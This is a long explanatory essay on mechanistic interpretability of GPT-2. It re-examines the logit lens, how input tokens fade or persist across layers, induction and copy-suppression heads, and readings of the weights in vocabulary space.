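Nostalgebraist expected GPT-2's readings to change gradually from the input token to the next token. In the 2020 charts, only the embedding decoded to the input. After one block, the readings already looked more like the final output, 47 blocks later, than like the input, and nostalgebraist concluded that "the input space immediately vanishes".

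In GPT-2, the state after the first block seldom decodes to the input token, but later tests show that it still contains the token. A state can contain a token without the logit lens ranking it near the top of its list.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

The original evidence was that KL(final ‖ layer), which measures how far a layer's logit lens output is from the final output, falls sharply across the first block. The size of this fall depends heavily on the starting value, which comes from applying the lens to the embedding.

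Because the weights are tied, the embedding of token t is row t of the matrix that scores it. Leaving aside the position vector, the subtraction of the mean and the learned half of the norm,

score(k) = W[k] · W[t] / σ

The input token's logit is the squared length of W[t] divided by σ. Any other token has a lower logit unless its row is much longer than W[t] and points in a similar direction. The embedding of "Hello" therefore decodes to "Hello" almost by construction.

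The reading is also nearly certain. In GPT-2 Small, a normalised state has a length of about 28, and two random rows of W have an average cosine similarity of about 0.22. If all rows had the same length r, the input token would lead a typical rival by

r × 28 × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 22r logits

Even a row length of 1.3 would give a lead of about 28 logits, which leaves the rival token with a probability of around 10⁻¹². Longer rows would make that probability even smaller.

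KL divergence penalises such a reading severely when the final output comes first. Suppose that GPT-2's final output gives "world" a probability of 0.5, and the embedding's reading gives it 10⁻¹². This one token adds

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 10⁻¹²) = 19.4 bits

to the divergence, or about 13.5 nats. If the embedding's reading were just as wrong but less sure of itself, the figure would be much smaller.

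We can see how much of the fall this accounts for by imagining a first block that erases the state, so that the lens gives each of the 50,257 tokens the same probability. In this example, the final output after "Hello" gives "Hello" a probability of one in a million and splits the rest evenly between "world" and "there".

| Reading | KL(final ‖ reading) | KL(input ‖ reading) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 38.9 bits | 0 |
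| All tokens equally likely | 14.6 bits | 15.6 bits |
| Final output | 0 | 19.9 bits |

The middle row contains no information about the next token, yet by the first measure it is 24 bits closer to the final output than the embedding is. A large fall in divergence after the first block can therefore come entirely from losing a confident wrong answer. No final output can be more than 15.6 bits (10.8 nats) from a uniform distribution. Nostalgebraist's charts had values well above 30 for the embedding, so a block that only flattened the distribution would have removed about half the divergence or more.

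GPT-2's first block does more than flatten the distribution, since some of the early guesses suit the text. But the size of the jump is poor evidence of this, or of how quickly the model moves towards its prediction.

### The comparison with the input

Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested measuring the divergence from the input instead, and nostalgebraist did so in the addendum. The first argument of KL(input ‖ layer) is the embedding's own reading, which puts nearly all its probability on the input token t. The sum then reduces to one term:

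KL(input ‖ layer l) ≈ −log₂ pₗ(t)

where pₗ(t) is the probability that the lens gives to the input token at layer l. The question becomes how improbable the input token is at each depth.

The new charts still had a jump after the embedding, but it was far smaller than in the original charts. Nostalgebraist kept the same colour scale, and the darkest colour, which marked a value of 30, never appeared. That is only a loose bound on the divergence, because 30 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in a billion.

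Nostalgebraist also charted the input token's rank at each layer, which is easier to interpret. The rank worsened quickly after the embedding but often stayed in the hundreds or thousands. A token placed at random would have an average rank of about 25,000. At rank 1,000, the input token still scores higher than 98% of the vocabulary.

A comma may rank high in many readings whatever the input token is, so its rank at a position where the input is a comma proves little by itself. A fair test would compare that rank with the comma's rank where the input is a different token, but the post doesn't do this. Still, a fixed preference for commas would give every comma about the same rank, and the three commas in the GPT-3 abstract followed very different paths. Context must therefore affect how much of the input token stays visible.

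Nostalgebraist guessed that GPT-2 preserves rare or surprising tokens so that it can copy them later. In another of the post's examples, the word "plasma" stayed strikingly visible, which fits this guess. But "G" and "PT", the two pieces of the unusual name "GPT", faded even on their first appearance in the passage. Nostalgebraist acknowledged this difficulty, and that the sense of what counted as well preserved was "a wild guess".

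### Why some block has to remove the token

Because GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding weights, decoding the embedding at any position gives a confident prediction that the input token will repeat. Text seldom repeats a token immediately, so this prediction is almost always wrong, and the blocks have to lower the input token's score.

The condition for this is simple. If the first block adds the update u₁, the lens will place another token k above the input token t when

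(W[k] − W[t]) · u₁ > W[t] · W[t] − W[k] · W[t]

(again leaving out positions and the smaller effects of the norm). The right-hand side is the input token's head start over k. The block can overcome it by writing against W[t], writing strongly along W[k], or both.

In the toy model, the row for "Hello" is (2, 0, 0) and the row for "world" is (0, 2, 0), so the head start is 4. The first block added (−2, 1, 2), which cancelled the 2 that marked the state as "Hello" and left that token with a probability of 0.5%. If the block had added (0, 3, 0) instead, the state would be (2, 3, 0). It would keep the 2 that marks "Hello", but the lens would still give "world" 77% and "Hello" only 15%. The top guess alone therefore doesn't show whether a block removed the input token or left it in place and added a stronger guess.

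The token ranks in GPT-2 are evidence for cancellation, because hundreds or thousands of tokens overtake the input token t, and raising each of them separately would be a roundabout way to do this. Subtracting a multiple of W[t] lowers t's score much faster than the scores of other tokens, about 4.5 times as fast as a typical one in GPT-2 Small, where the average cosine similarity is 0.22.

Tied weights explain why GPT-2 has to remove the input token, but not why it does so this early. BLOOM and OPT 125M remove it much later, and the lens often still returns the input token more than halfway through their layers.

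One commenter under the post found the early jump unsurprising, reasoning that the embedding is a prediction based on a single word, while the first block brings in hundreds of words of context. But the embedding decodes to the input word itself, not to a prediction. The first block could correct that without any context, since the direction to cancel depends only on which token it is.

### The first MLP as a second embedding

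Researchers who work on GPT-2 Small have an informal explanation that puts most of the change in the first block's MLP. After the first block, the state at position i is

h₁ = W[t] + P[i] + a₁ + MLP(norm(W[t] + P[i] + a₁))

where a₁ is the output of the first attention part. If a₁ matters little, everything on the right depends only on the token and its position. The first block then works roughly like a second embedding table, which the model computes instead of storing, and the later blocks take their information about the token from this table.

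Such a table would be useful to a model with tied weights because each row of W is used in two ways. The row for "Hello" has to represent that token to later blocks when the model reads it, and also match the final state when "Hello" comes next. The best vector for the first use may not be the best for the second. A separate output matrix would solve the problem but add about 80 million weights to the largest model. The first MLP has about 20 million weights, too few to store an arbitrary new vector for every token, but it can transform the existing vectors.

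The researcher who offered this account online had only medium confidence in it and hadn't checked whether it held for the larger GPT-2 models. The main evidence was that removing the first MLP ruins GPT-2's performance, while removing any other MLP doesn't. Lad and colleagues also found that deleting the whole first block was catastrophic, but such a result doesn't show what the block contributes.

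*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides a more specific test. It examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

They then knocked out one MLP at a time by replacing its output with its average output over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. The average keeps whatever the template fixes, such as the grammar, and removes whatever depends on the particular names. The model still did the task well when they knocked out any MLP after the first. When they knocked out the first, the average logit difference changed sign, so on average the model preferred the wrong name.

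The knockout changed only what the MLP wrote, so the embeddings of the names were still in the stream. The raw embeddings evidently weren't enough for the later blocks, which needed the version that the first MLP produces. This is what one would expect if the first MLP works as part of the embedding.

It isn't proof, though. Knocking out all the later MLPs brought the logit difference to −1.1, about as bad as knocking out the first one, so the later MLPs are also necessary as a group. The test covers a single task on the smallest GPT-2. It also doesn't show whether the first MLP cancels a name's old direction, writes a new one, or does both.

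On this account, the first block keeps the token but re-encodes it. The lens decodes every state with W, so it shows a sudden break after the first block, when the token is no longer in the form that W uses.

### Can a linear reader still find the token?

Soon after the post appeared, a commenter, evhub, proposed testing this directly by training a linear model to reconstruct the input token from the states at different depths. This could be one model for all layers or a separate one for each. The accuracy at each layer would show how easily the token could still be recovered. Comparing the fitted matrix with W would give a clue to how GPT-2 stores the token. It might be recoverable only from the guess it leads to, or it might occupy directions that hardly affect the output.

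Nostalgebraist liked the idea but doubted that GPT-2 had spare directions. The embedding already represents about 50,000 tokens in 1,600 dimensions, so leaving some dimensions unused for output would be wasteful. Nostalgebraist suggested that the model might instead borrow the directions of tokens that are nearly impossible in the context, use them for computation in the middle layers and subtract the result at the end.

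Under both ideas, the state could still contain a token that the lens misses. A 1,600-dimensional space can hold far more than 1,600 nearly perpendicular directions. A component of the state along one of them could add a little to thousands of logits without putting any one token on top, and a trained probe could still detect it.

Before the post, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) estimated how much the state at each layer reveals about the input token in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained models with six layers and 512 numbers in each state. The models were trained on the same text for three tasks, including predicting the next word, as GPT-2 does, and filling in masked words, as BERT does.

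In their first method, they collected the states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the states at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between cluster and token. This measures how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the token. In the next-word model, information about the input token declined steadily from layer to layer while information about the next token grew. In the masked-word model, information about the input token fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to produce a word at the same position.

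The second method measured the share of a state's nearest neighbours that came from the same word. For each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 of its states with 9,000 states of words with similar embeddings, such as "is", "are", "was" and "were". This share followed almost the same curves. In the next-word model, the states of these four verbs mixed together more in deeper layers.

These results support the gradual change that nostalgebraist originally expected, rather than a sudden loss. However, they come from six-layer models, not the 48-layer GPT-2. The clusters also discard detail, so the first method can miss information that is present in a state but isn't the main factor in where that state lies relative to the others. The neighbour test has the same weakness.

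Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, ran nearly the experiment that evhub had proposed, but on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b rather than GPT-2. At the embedding, each of the 32 layers and the final output, they trained separate linear classifiers to identify the current token, each of the three tokens before it and the one after it. They trained the classifiers on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile.

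On average across 273,000 new tokens from the Pile, accuracy again changed gradually, with the Llama-2 classifiers getting worse at identifying the current and previous tokens layer by layer as they got better at predicting the next one. But at the last token of a name or word that the model reads in several pieces, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy on both the current and previous tokens dropped sharply within the early layers. The first and middle pieces of names didn't show this drop.

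Feucht and colleagues think the drop comes from a process that combines the pieces into one unit with its own meaning. It would make sense for the model to stop storing "Wars" as a separate word once the state represents the film. They also checked whether the drop occurred because the classifiers had seen too few names in training, but found that names and other sequences were about equally frequent in the training text.

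This might explain why "PT", the last piece of "GPT", faded early in the 2020 charts. It doesn't explain why "G", the first piece, faded as well. It also applies to GPT-2 only if the two families of models treat split words alike, which Feucht and colleagues didn't test.

Wang and colleagues examined three attention heads in blocks 9 and 10 of GPT-2 (counting from 0) that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. They took the state at each name at the end of the first block, just after its MLP, passed it through the matrix that determines what such a head writes, and decoded the result with the final norm and unembedding. For each of the three heads, the original name was among the top five of the 50,257 tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples. For an average head, the figure was below 20%.

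A fixed linear map that GPT-2 already contains can recover the input token from the state after the first block, even though each head passes on only 64 numbers. This is strong evidence against the literal claim that GPT-2 discards the input token. However, Wang and colleagues tested only names, drawn from a list of 100 common first names, and only the state after the first block.

### Recovering the prompt exactly

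If a linear classifier can't recover the input token at some layer, that doesn't prove the token is gone, since a more complex classifier might recover it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in the strictest sense, a model like GPT-2 never loses its input. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. They prove that for models of this type, the state at the last position is almost surely different for every possible prompt.

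The proof has three steps:

1. Every operation in the model is smooth in a strong mathematical sense. For any two different prompts, the weights that give both exactly the same state therefore form a set of measure zero (like a line drawn on a sheet of paper, which takes up no area), unless every choice of weights does so.
2. Some choice of weights does separate the two prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. Random starting weights then have zero probability of landing in the exceptional set.
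3. Training by gradient descent changes the weights smoothly and can't push them into that set in any finite number of steps.

Exceptions are possible if someone builds them in, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings or by rounding the numbers coarsely.

The theorem covers idealised models with exact arithmetic, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real ones, including the GPT-2 family. Over a large set of prompts, they measured the smallest distance between the last-position states of any two prompts at each layer. It was always far above 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision. In GPT-2 Small, the distances grew with depth. This doesn't necessarily mean that deeper states distinguish prompts better, because distances also grow when the state vectors get longer.

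They turned the result into an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the states at all positions of one layer. Because each state depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. It runs the model on candidate tokens for the first position until the computed state matches the observed one. With the first token known, it does the same for the second, and so on to the end.

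Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to recover GPT-2 Small's input from the states after the last block, where one would least expect to find it because the lens there gives the model's actual next-token prediction. Their prompts were the first ten tokens of web documents. For each position, their method starts from an arbitrary embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model produces nearly the observed state. It then runs the model on the real tokens nearest to that embedding and keeps the first one that reproduces the state.

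With up to 2,000 candidates per position, their method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With more optimisation steps and up to 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts exactly. In a direct comparison, the published SIPIT code recovered all 100 prompts and was about 27 to 47 times faster. Most of their method's errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together, but it recovered content words almost perfectly.

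These results show that GPT-2 Small does not lose the input, at least for short prompts, because even the last state still determines it. But they can't show how much the first block changes the state. Recovery succeeds even after the last block, where the state clearly doesn't resemble the input, so success after the first block wouldn't show that the token is still easy to reach. The method also needs the model's weights, the tokens recovered so far and many runs of GPT-2 for each position. A later block can't run such a search, because it has only the state it receives and one pass of attention and MLP. The linear tests are therefore the better guide to how easily a later block can reach the token.

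## How does GPT-2 copy a word it seems to have lost?

One prompt in *interpreting GPT* opens with "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and continues with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" as the next word, since the same phrase appeared earlier in the text. But under the logit lens, "plasma" ranks low at that position until the very last layers.

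Another example used a text that repeats itself, as GPT-2's own output does when it gets stuck in a loop. Even after several repetitions, the lens showed the pattern only in the upper half of the network. Nostalgebraist found this surprising because the repetition is obvious in the text, and a simple rule to continue any repetition would have given the answer early in the network.

Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-2 discards the input token after the first block, because it should then have no "plasma" left to copy.

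### The explanations offered in 2020

Nostalgebraist's main guess was that GPT-2 specially preserves rare tokens, which fits "plasma" but not "GPT". The guess also assumes that a later position can copy a token only if that token stays visible to the lens. But attention heads read states with their own matrices, not with W, and the heads that Wang and colleagues studied could recover a name from the state after the first block.

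The proposal to feed true tokens into the late layers came from a similar worry, that wrong guesses there would hide the word the text had actually used. The early layers couldn't mark that word for special treatment, because the wrong guess forms only in later layers. The change was meant only for generating text, because it would have been too slow for training. Nostalgebraist soon doubted that GPT-2 needed this help, but had "no idea" how it managed without it.

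### Copying with two heads

Elhage and colleagues found a mechanism in 2021, in small models with two layers of attention and no MLPs. A year later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for it in 34 models of up to 13 billion weights. It needs two attention heads in different blocks. To follow it on the plasma prompt, count each word and punctuation mark as one token:

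| Position | Token | Token before it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | say | people |
| 6 | plasma | say |
| 7 | , | plasma |
| … | … | … |
| 19 | people | when |
| 20 | say | people |

1. In an early block, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. Position 6 now holds "plasma" together with a mark for "say".
2. In a later block, an induction head at position 20 compares the current token, "say", with the marks at all earlier positions. Only position 6 has a mark for "say", so it gets most of the attention weight.
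3. The induction head multiplies the state at position 6 by a matrix of its own and adds the result to the state at position 20. This matrix raises the score of whichever token the head attends to, so the logit of "plasma" goes up.

The mark only determines where the head attends. The head copies content from the word at that position through a different matrix. The mechanism needs two blocks because a head scores a pair of positions using only their two states, and without the mark the state at position 6 wouldn't show which word came before it. Single-layer models never develop induction heads.

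GPT-2 may also copy through a "pointer-arithmetic" method, which Olsson and colleagues report evidence of and which relies on the position vectors that GPT-2 adds to its embeddings. A head at position 20 attends to the earlier "say" at position 5 and copies that position's vector, P[5], into the current state. A later head turns P[5] into something that matches P[6], the vector for the next position, and so attends to "plasma". This method doesn't need a mark at position 6.

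### Why the lens misses the word

The lens reading at the second "say" depends only on the state at position 20, which after l blocks is

hₗ(20) = W[say] + P[20] + (everything that blocks 1 to l have added at position 20)

"Plasma" stays at position 6, in a different column of the chart from position 20. MLPs work on one position at a time, so only attention can copy the word to position 20, either directly or through the positions in between. Until a head does this, the lens at position 20 shows what GPT-2 predicts after "when people say" in general.

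Suppose the toy model's input is "Hello world Hello", and the first block again turns the state at the last "Hello" into (0, 1, 2), which the lens decodes as "there" with 72% and "world" with 6%. If an induction head in the second block attends to "world" and adds (0, 4, 0), the state becomes (0, 5, 2) and "world" rises to 77%. The last column of the chart would suggest that the model had only just computed the answer, even though the second position had held "world" from the start.

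A commenter under the post suggested that GPT-2 might be losing the token and then recovering it, as models trained to fill in masked words do. But those models lose and recover the token at the same position. This doesn't explain how GPT-2 predicts "plasma" at the second "say", because "plasma" was not the input at that position.

### Does GPT-2 really work this way?

The strongest evidence comes from much smaller models. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, so knowledge of language couldn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. In a replication published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the attention pattern of each head in a two-layer model with an idealised one. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the loss that removing the previous-token head would have caused.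 The idealised induction head attended to the token after the last copy of the current token, or to the first token if there was no earlier copy. This recovered about 65%, and matching on two tokens instead of one added another 10%.

Olsson and colleagues said they could not yet reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, which GPT-2 has, and they described the evidence for large models as mostly correlational. In GPT-2 Small, however, researchers have identified individual heads involved in induction. *Talking Heads* (2024) studies how a previous-token head, 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from 0), passes its signal to an induction head, 5.5.

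GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examines why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads, and finds that some match a short stretch of preceding text and others a longer one. Matching a longer stretch could help with the plasma prompt. At the comma after "Other times", the two earlier commas are followed by different words, "when" and "they". A head that matches only the comma can't choose between them, but one that also compares the words before it might. The second "say" has no such conflict, because there is only one earlier "say" and the two words before it also match.

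*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* also estimates that at least 90% of GPT-2 Small's heads have several unrelated roles. So a head labeled an "induction head" for one of its roles may do something else on other text.

An induction head can help choose the answer many layers before the answer appears under the lens, without writing a prediction itself. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about Mary and John, its induction heads act at the second "John", where they mark the name as a repeat and indicate where it first occurred. Later heads use this information to avoid "John", and others copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

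### Where are the induction heads?

If induction heads were only in the last few blocks, that alone would explain why "plasma" appears late. The standard way to find them is to give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy, then measure how much each head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The web page *Induction Mosaic* shows the results for about 40 open models.

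Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran this test on 12 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2, using 1,000 sequences with 50 random tokens each. They counted the top 2% of heads as induction heads, or 24 of the 1,200 heads in the largest GPT-2. Across the models, these heads were generally in the early-middle layers. In another replication published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum reported that induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mostly start around the middle of the network. His example from the largest GPT-2 was head 20 in layer 21, the 22nd of 48 blocks. When he gave the model the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book twice, this head attended from nearly every token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first copy.

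This fits the looping text well. If most copying starts near the middle of the network, the lower half should show little sign of a repeating pattern, however often the text repeats. But it doesn't fit the plasma prompt, where a copy made by a head in layer 21 could have shown up in any of the 26 blocks after it.

However, the test measures only where a head attends, not what it writes. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by both. The difference matters because, in their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the token that should come next but lowered its score.

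### A head that prevents copying

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied an attention head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses copying, head 7 in layer 10 (layers are numbered 0 to 11). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

They showed this partly from the weights alone. They represented each token by the output of the first MLP, which they treat as GPT-2 Small's effective embedding, and worked out which scores the head would change on attending to that token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. This also bears on input discarding. The test on names covered only 100 first names, while this one covers the whole vocabulary, and a fixed matrix could still identify most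 tokens from what the first MLP had written. (The calculation leaves out everything that context adds to a real state.)

They then checked how the head behaves on real text. They replaced everything in it except copy suppression with average values, and measured how far GPT-2's predictions moved from the original ones:

share explained = 1 − KL(original ‖ only copy suppression kept) / KL(original ‖ whole head averaged)

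The result was 76.9%, averaged over an open copy of GPT-2's training text, so about a quarter of the head's effect on the output remains unexplained. In GPT-2 Medium, the same kind of weight analysis picked out two heads that also push against the right answer in the Mary and John task, but McDougall and colleagues don't claim to understand how copy suppression works in larger models.

They also don't know why training produces such heads. The heads may stop GPT-2 from being overconfident, since removing this head's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. The heads may also correct crude copying by earlier heads, or counteract tied weights, which make every embedding predict its own token. Tied weights can't be the full explanation, because weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

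Copy suppression probably doesn't explain the delay in the plasma example. The head acts on words that earlier layers already predict, so it can suppress a copy only after the copy has appeared. If GPT-2 XL had copied "plasma" at mid-depth and then suppressed it, the lens should have shown the word rising, falling and rising again, but the post describes only a poor rank until the very end.

### Why does the copy appear so late?

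Nobody in these studies traced which heads write "plasma" in the largest GPT-2, so the delay remains unexplained. It could have at least three causes, each of which would leave different evidence.

The head that fetches the word may be in the last few blocks. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads generally in the early-middle layers, but that doesn't rule out a few much higher up. If the head is that late, "plasma" would have to remain readable at position 6 until nearly the end, long after that position had started predicting the comma. That would explain why the first "plasma" is so visible in the 2020 charts. One could test this by measuring how strongly position 20 attends to position 6 in each block.

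A mid-depth head may also bring the word over early, but in a form that W doesn't decode, so that later blocks have to convert it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* gives some reason to consider this. It reports that four open-source models have some heads that copy individual tokens and others that copy a representation of a whole word's meaning, which is also useful for translation. That meaning would still have to be converted into the token "plasma" before the lens could show it. If GPT-2 works like this, a decoder fitted to each layer should find the word well before the plain lens does.

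The copy could also build up too gradually for the chart to show. At the second "say", the model has only one earlier occurrence to copy from, while a looping text has many, and plenty of other words can follow "when people say". If several heads each add a little to the score of "plasma", the word could climb from rank 20,000 to rank 200 without the change showing on the post's main rank charts, which stop at 100. Splitting the final logit of "plasma" by head would show whether the increase came from one late contribution or many earlier ones.

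Deleting the suspected heads one at a time would be a less reliable test, because other heads can make up for the loss. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 Small, later heads partly compensated. Two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation, because they lowered the name's score less when there was less copying to suppress. Deleting the head that writes "plasma" could therefore lower the word's final score only slightly, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the head hardly mattered.

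## Does GPT-2 think in predictions?

Nostalgebraist's boldest idea in *interpreting GPT* was about how GPT-2 works, not just what its states look like when decoded. Nostalgebraist suggests, "more speculatively", that GPT "mostly 'thinks in predictive space'". On this view, the model immediately turns each input into a predicted output, then refines its guesses in light of other guesses, which are also changing. Later in the post, nostalgebraist writes of the layers after the input that "we're in output space the whole way". Both sentences remain in the post, although nostalgebraist has since added an addendum and a second notebook.

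The word "space" can mislead here. Multiplying any list of 1,600 numbers by W gives a score for every token, so every possible state is in output space in the mathematical sense. The claim says something only if it concerns what GPT-2 stores and what its blocks do. It could mean any of these, from weakest to strongest:

1. Decoding a middle state gives a reasonable guess about the next token.
2. Most of the blocks' work consists of improving such guesses.
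3. GPT-2 keeps nothing important in any other form.

A model could have readable states even if most of its computation didn't go into guesses. For example, it could keep a running guess in a small part of the state while most blocks computed something else.

Nostalgebraist firmly claims that GPT-2's internal states decode to guesses about the next token, and speculates that GPT-2's work is "mostly" improving those guesses. Nostalgebraist also acknowledges that the states hold other information. The phrase "the whole way" describes how the decoded guesses look from layer to layer, not everything a state contains, though it sounds like a stronger claim.

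### The argument from a deadline

GPT-2 has no encoder, the separate stack of blocks that some transformers use to process the input, so the same blocks have to turn a state that starts as token i into a prediction of token i+1. Nostalgebraist reasoned that the more blocks keep the state close to token i, the fewer remain to convert it into a prediction. It would then make sense for GPT-2 to convert early and use the remaining blocks to improve the prediction.

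But the conversion could start late and still meet the deadline. If eight blocks are enough to make a prediction, the largest GPT-2 could use its first forty to process the input. The argument also assumes that a state can't hold both the token and the prediction, but in the toy model, the state (2, 3, 0) decodes to "world" and still contains the 2 that marks "Hello".

The argument also leaves out later positions, which can all read the state at position i through attention. Training adds up the penalties at all positions, so it shapes that state to help later predictions as well as the one at i. The state at "Mary" should turn into a guess such as "and" to predict the next token, but it should still hold "Mary" for a head that has to copy the name ten tokens later. Only the last block's output serves the position's own prediction alone, because no later block reads it.

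Nostalgebraist considered whether GPT-2 might reconcile the two uses by keeping "plasma" as "the kind of word that comes after plasma", so that the prediction itself identifies the input. Nostalgebraist wasn't convinced, partly because each layer would have to memorise the translation separately. If the idea were right, the earliest readings should also look like guesses made from a single word, but they are just as often nonsense.

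Tests on names give another reason to doubt that GPT-2 thinks in predictions. "Mary" and "Susan" tend to be followed by much the same words, yet Wang and colleagues found that three attention heads in GPT-2 Small could usually identify the exact name from the state after the first block. That state must therefore hold more specific information than a rough prediction of the next word.

### What the MLPs write

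If the blocks work on guesses, their updates should make sense as words too. An MLP's update is a weighted sum,

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

where vᵢ is the output vector of unit i, which never changes, and mᵢ is its activation, which depends on the text. Leaving out the final norm, unit i adds mᵢ(W[k] · vᵢ) to the logit of token k. One can therefore list the tokens that a unit favours without running the model on any text.

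In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) drew ten units at random from each block of the 12-block GPT-2 and showed graduate students the 30 tokens that each unit favours most. The students looked for patterns shared by at least four of the 30. One unit favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", another "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds", and a third "which", "whose" and "whom".

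Overall, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. Patterns of meaning alone covered 24.9% of the tokens for the real vectors and 4% for the random ones. The 2020 post had no such baseline. Most of the tokens for the real vectors still fitted no pattern, although Geva and colleagues think the students missed some patterns because they saw the tokens without context.

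The students had much less success with the output of a whole MLP. They matched 46% of its top tokens to a pattern, but only 11.8% after excluding patterns that were just common function words or punctuation. The toy model shows how the sum of readable updates can be unreadable. A unit that adds (0, 2, 0) raises "world" by 4 and "again" by 2, and a unit that adds (0, 0, 2) raises "there" by 4 and "again" by 2. Together they raise all three words by 4, so none of them stands out.

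A readable unit isn't necessarily a prediction of the next word, either. The unit whose top tokens include "coffee" and "tea" may raise the odds that the next word is a drink, or it may record that the text is about a café, which could be useful many words later. Its top tokens would be the same in both cases. Geva and colleagues describe the units as representing general concepts rather than particular next tokens.

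They also tested whether the word lists predict what the units do. They found ten units that favour words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at a high value while GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. The word lists were therefore good enough to steer the model. But the residual stream carries a unit's output to the unembedding, so a strong push towards "thank" should favour polite words whether or not GPT-2 normally uses these units to make guesses.

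### Rewriting all the weights as words

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea to every weight matrix, working mainly with GPT-2 Medium. Their method rests on a short piece of algebra. Let s = Wh be the list of scores for a state h, again without the norm. As long as the columns of W are linearly independent, there is a matrix W⁺ that undoes the multiplication, so that W⁺s = h. If M is the matrix through which an attention head turns the state it reads into the update it writes, then

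W(Mh) = (W M W⁺) s

The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every vocabulary token. Each entry describes how one token's score in the state that the head reads affects another token's score in the update. Dar and colleagues similarly treat the matrices that determine where a head attends as tables of how strongly pairs of tokens interact.

This rewriting works for any model with such a W, including nostalgebraist's imaginary model with rotated layers, so we can't learn anything about GPT-2 from the fact that it is possible. It is evidence if people can make sense of the result, and Dar and colleagues report that they can. For example, when the researchers trained GPT-2 further to classify film reviews, the changes in its weights decoded to words that describe how people feel about films.

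"Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space" simplifies the model by leaving out layer norm and biases. It also uses the transpose of the embedding matrix instead of the exact inverse, because people can read only the top few of 50,000 tokens, and the top few from the exact inverse represent the vector poorly.

In their most ambitious test, Dar and colleagues used the vocabulary to translate between two models. They went from a model they had trained to classify film reviews to one with only general training, using the models' embedding matrices. Without any further training, the combination classified reviews with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, in 30% of the cases. The vocabulary evidently captures something that the models share, but most attempts didn't reach that accuracy. The paper draws the suitably limited conclusion that one can understand these models in embedding space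 "at least in part".

### Words that GPT-2 uses as ingredients

Attention heads also write updates that decode to words. *VISIT* examines them in GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is". For each head, it compares the top 50 tokens decoded from the head's output with the top 50 in GPT-2's final output. The overlap grows with depth, then drops somewhat in the last blocks. There is no such relationship before a head's output passes through the matrix that converts it for the residual stream, so the head's internal values are not in vocabulary form.

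In one example, given "The capital of Japan is the city of", an attention layer raised the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. The two heads with the largest outputs decoded to "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". Neither is a likely next word, so they look less like predictions than like information GPT-2 combines into "Tokyo". This is a single prompt, and the paper acknowledges that no causal tests were run.

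Decoding an update on its own can also mislead about its effect. In the Mary and John task, the output of one attention part of GPT-2 Small decoded to "John", with "Mary" second at around 2%. But after GPT-2 added this output to the stream, the lens gave "Mary" almost 93%. An update changes a state that already favours some tokens, so the top token from decoding the update alone may not be the one whose probability rises.

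These studies support the idea that much of GPT-2's machinery reads and writes in directions that correspond to words, but they don't show that those words are predictions.

### How much of the work improves the guess?

Geva and colleagues also studied how MLPs change the leading candidates in GPT-2 Medium, using 2,000 examples from Wikipedia. For each MLP, they took the ten units that contributed most to the update and measured how much each added to a particular token's score.

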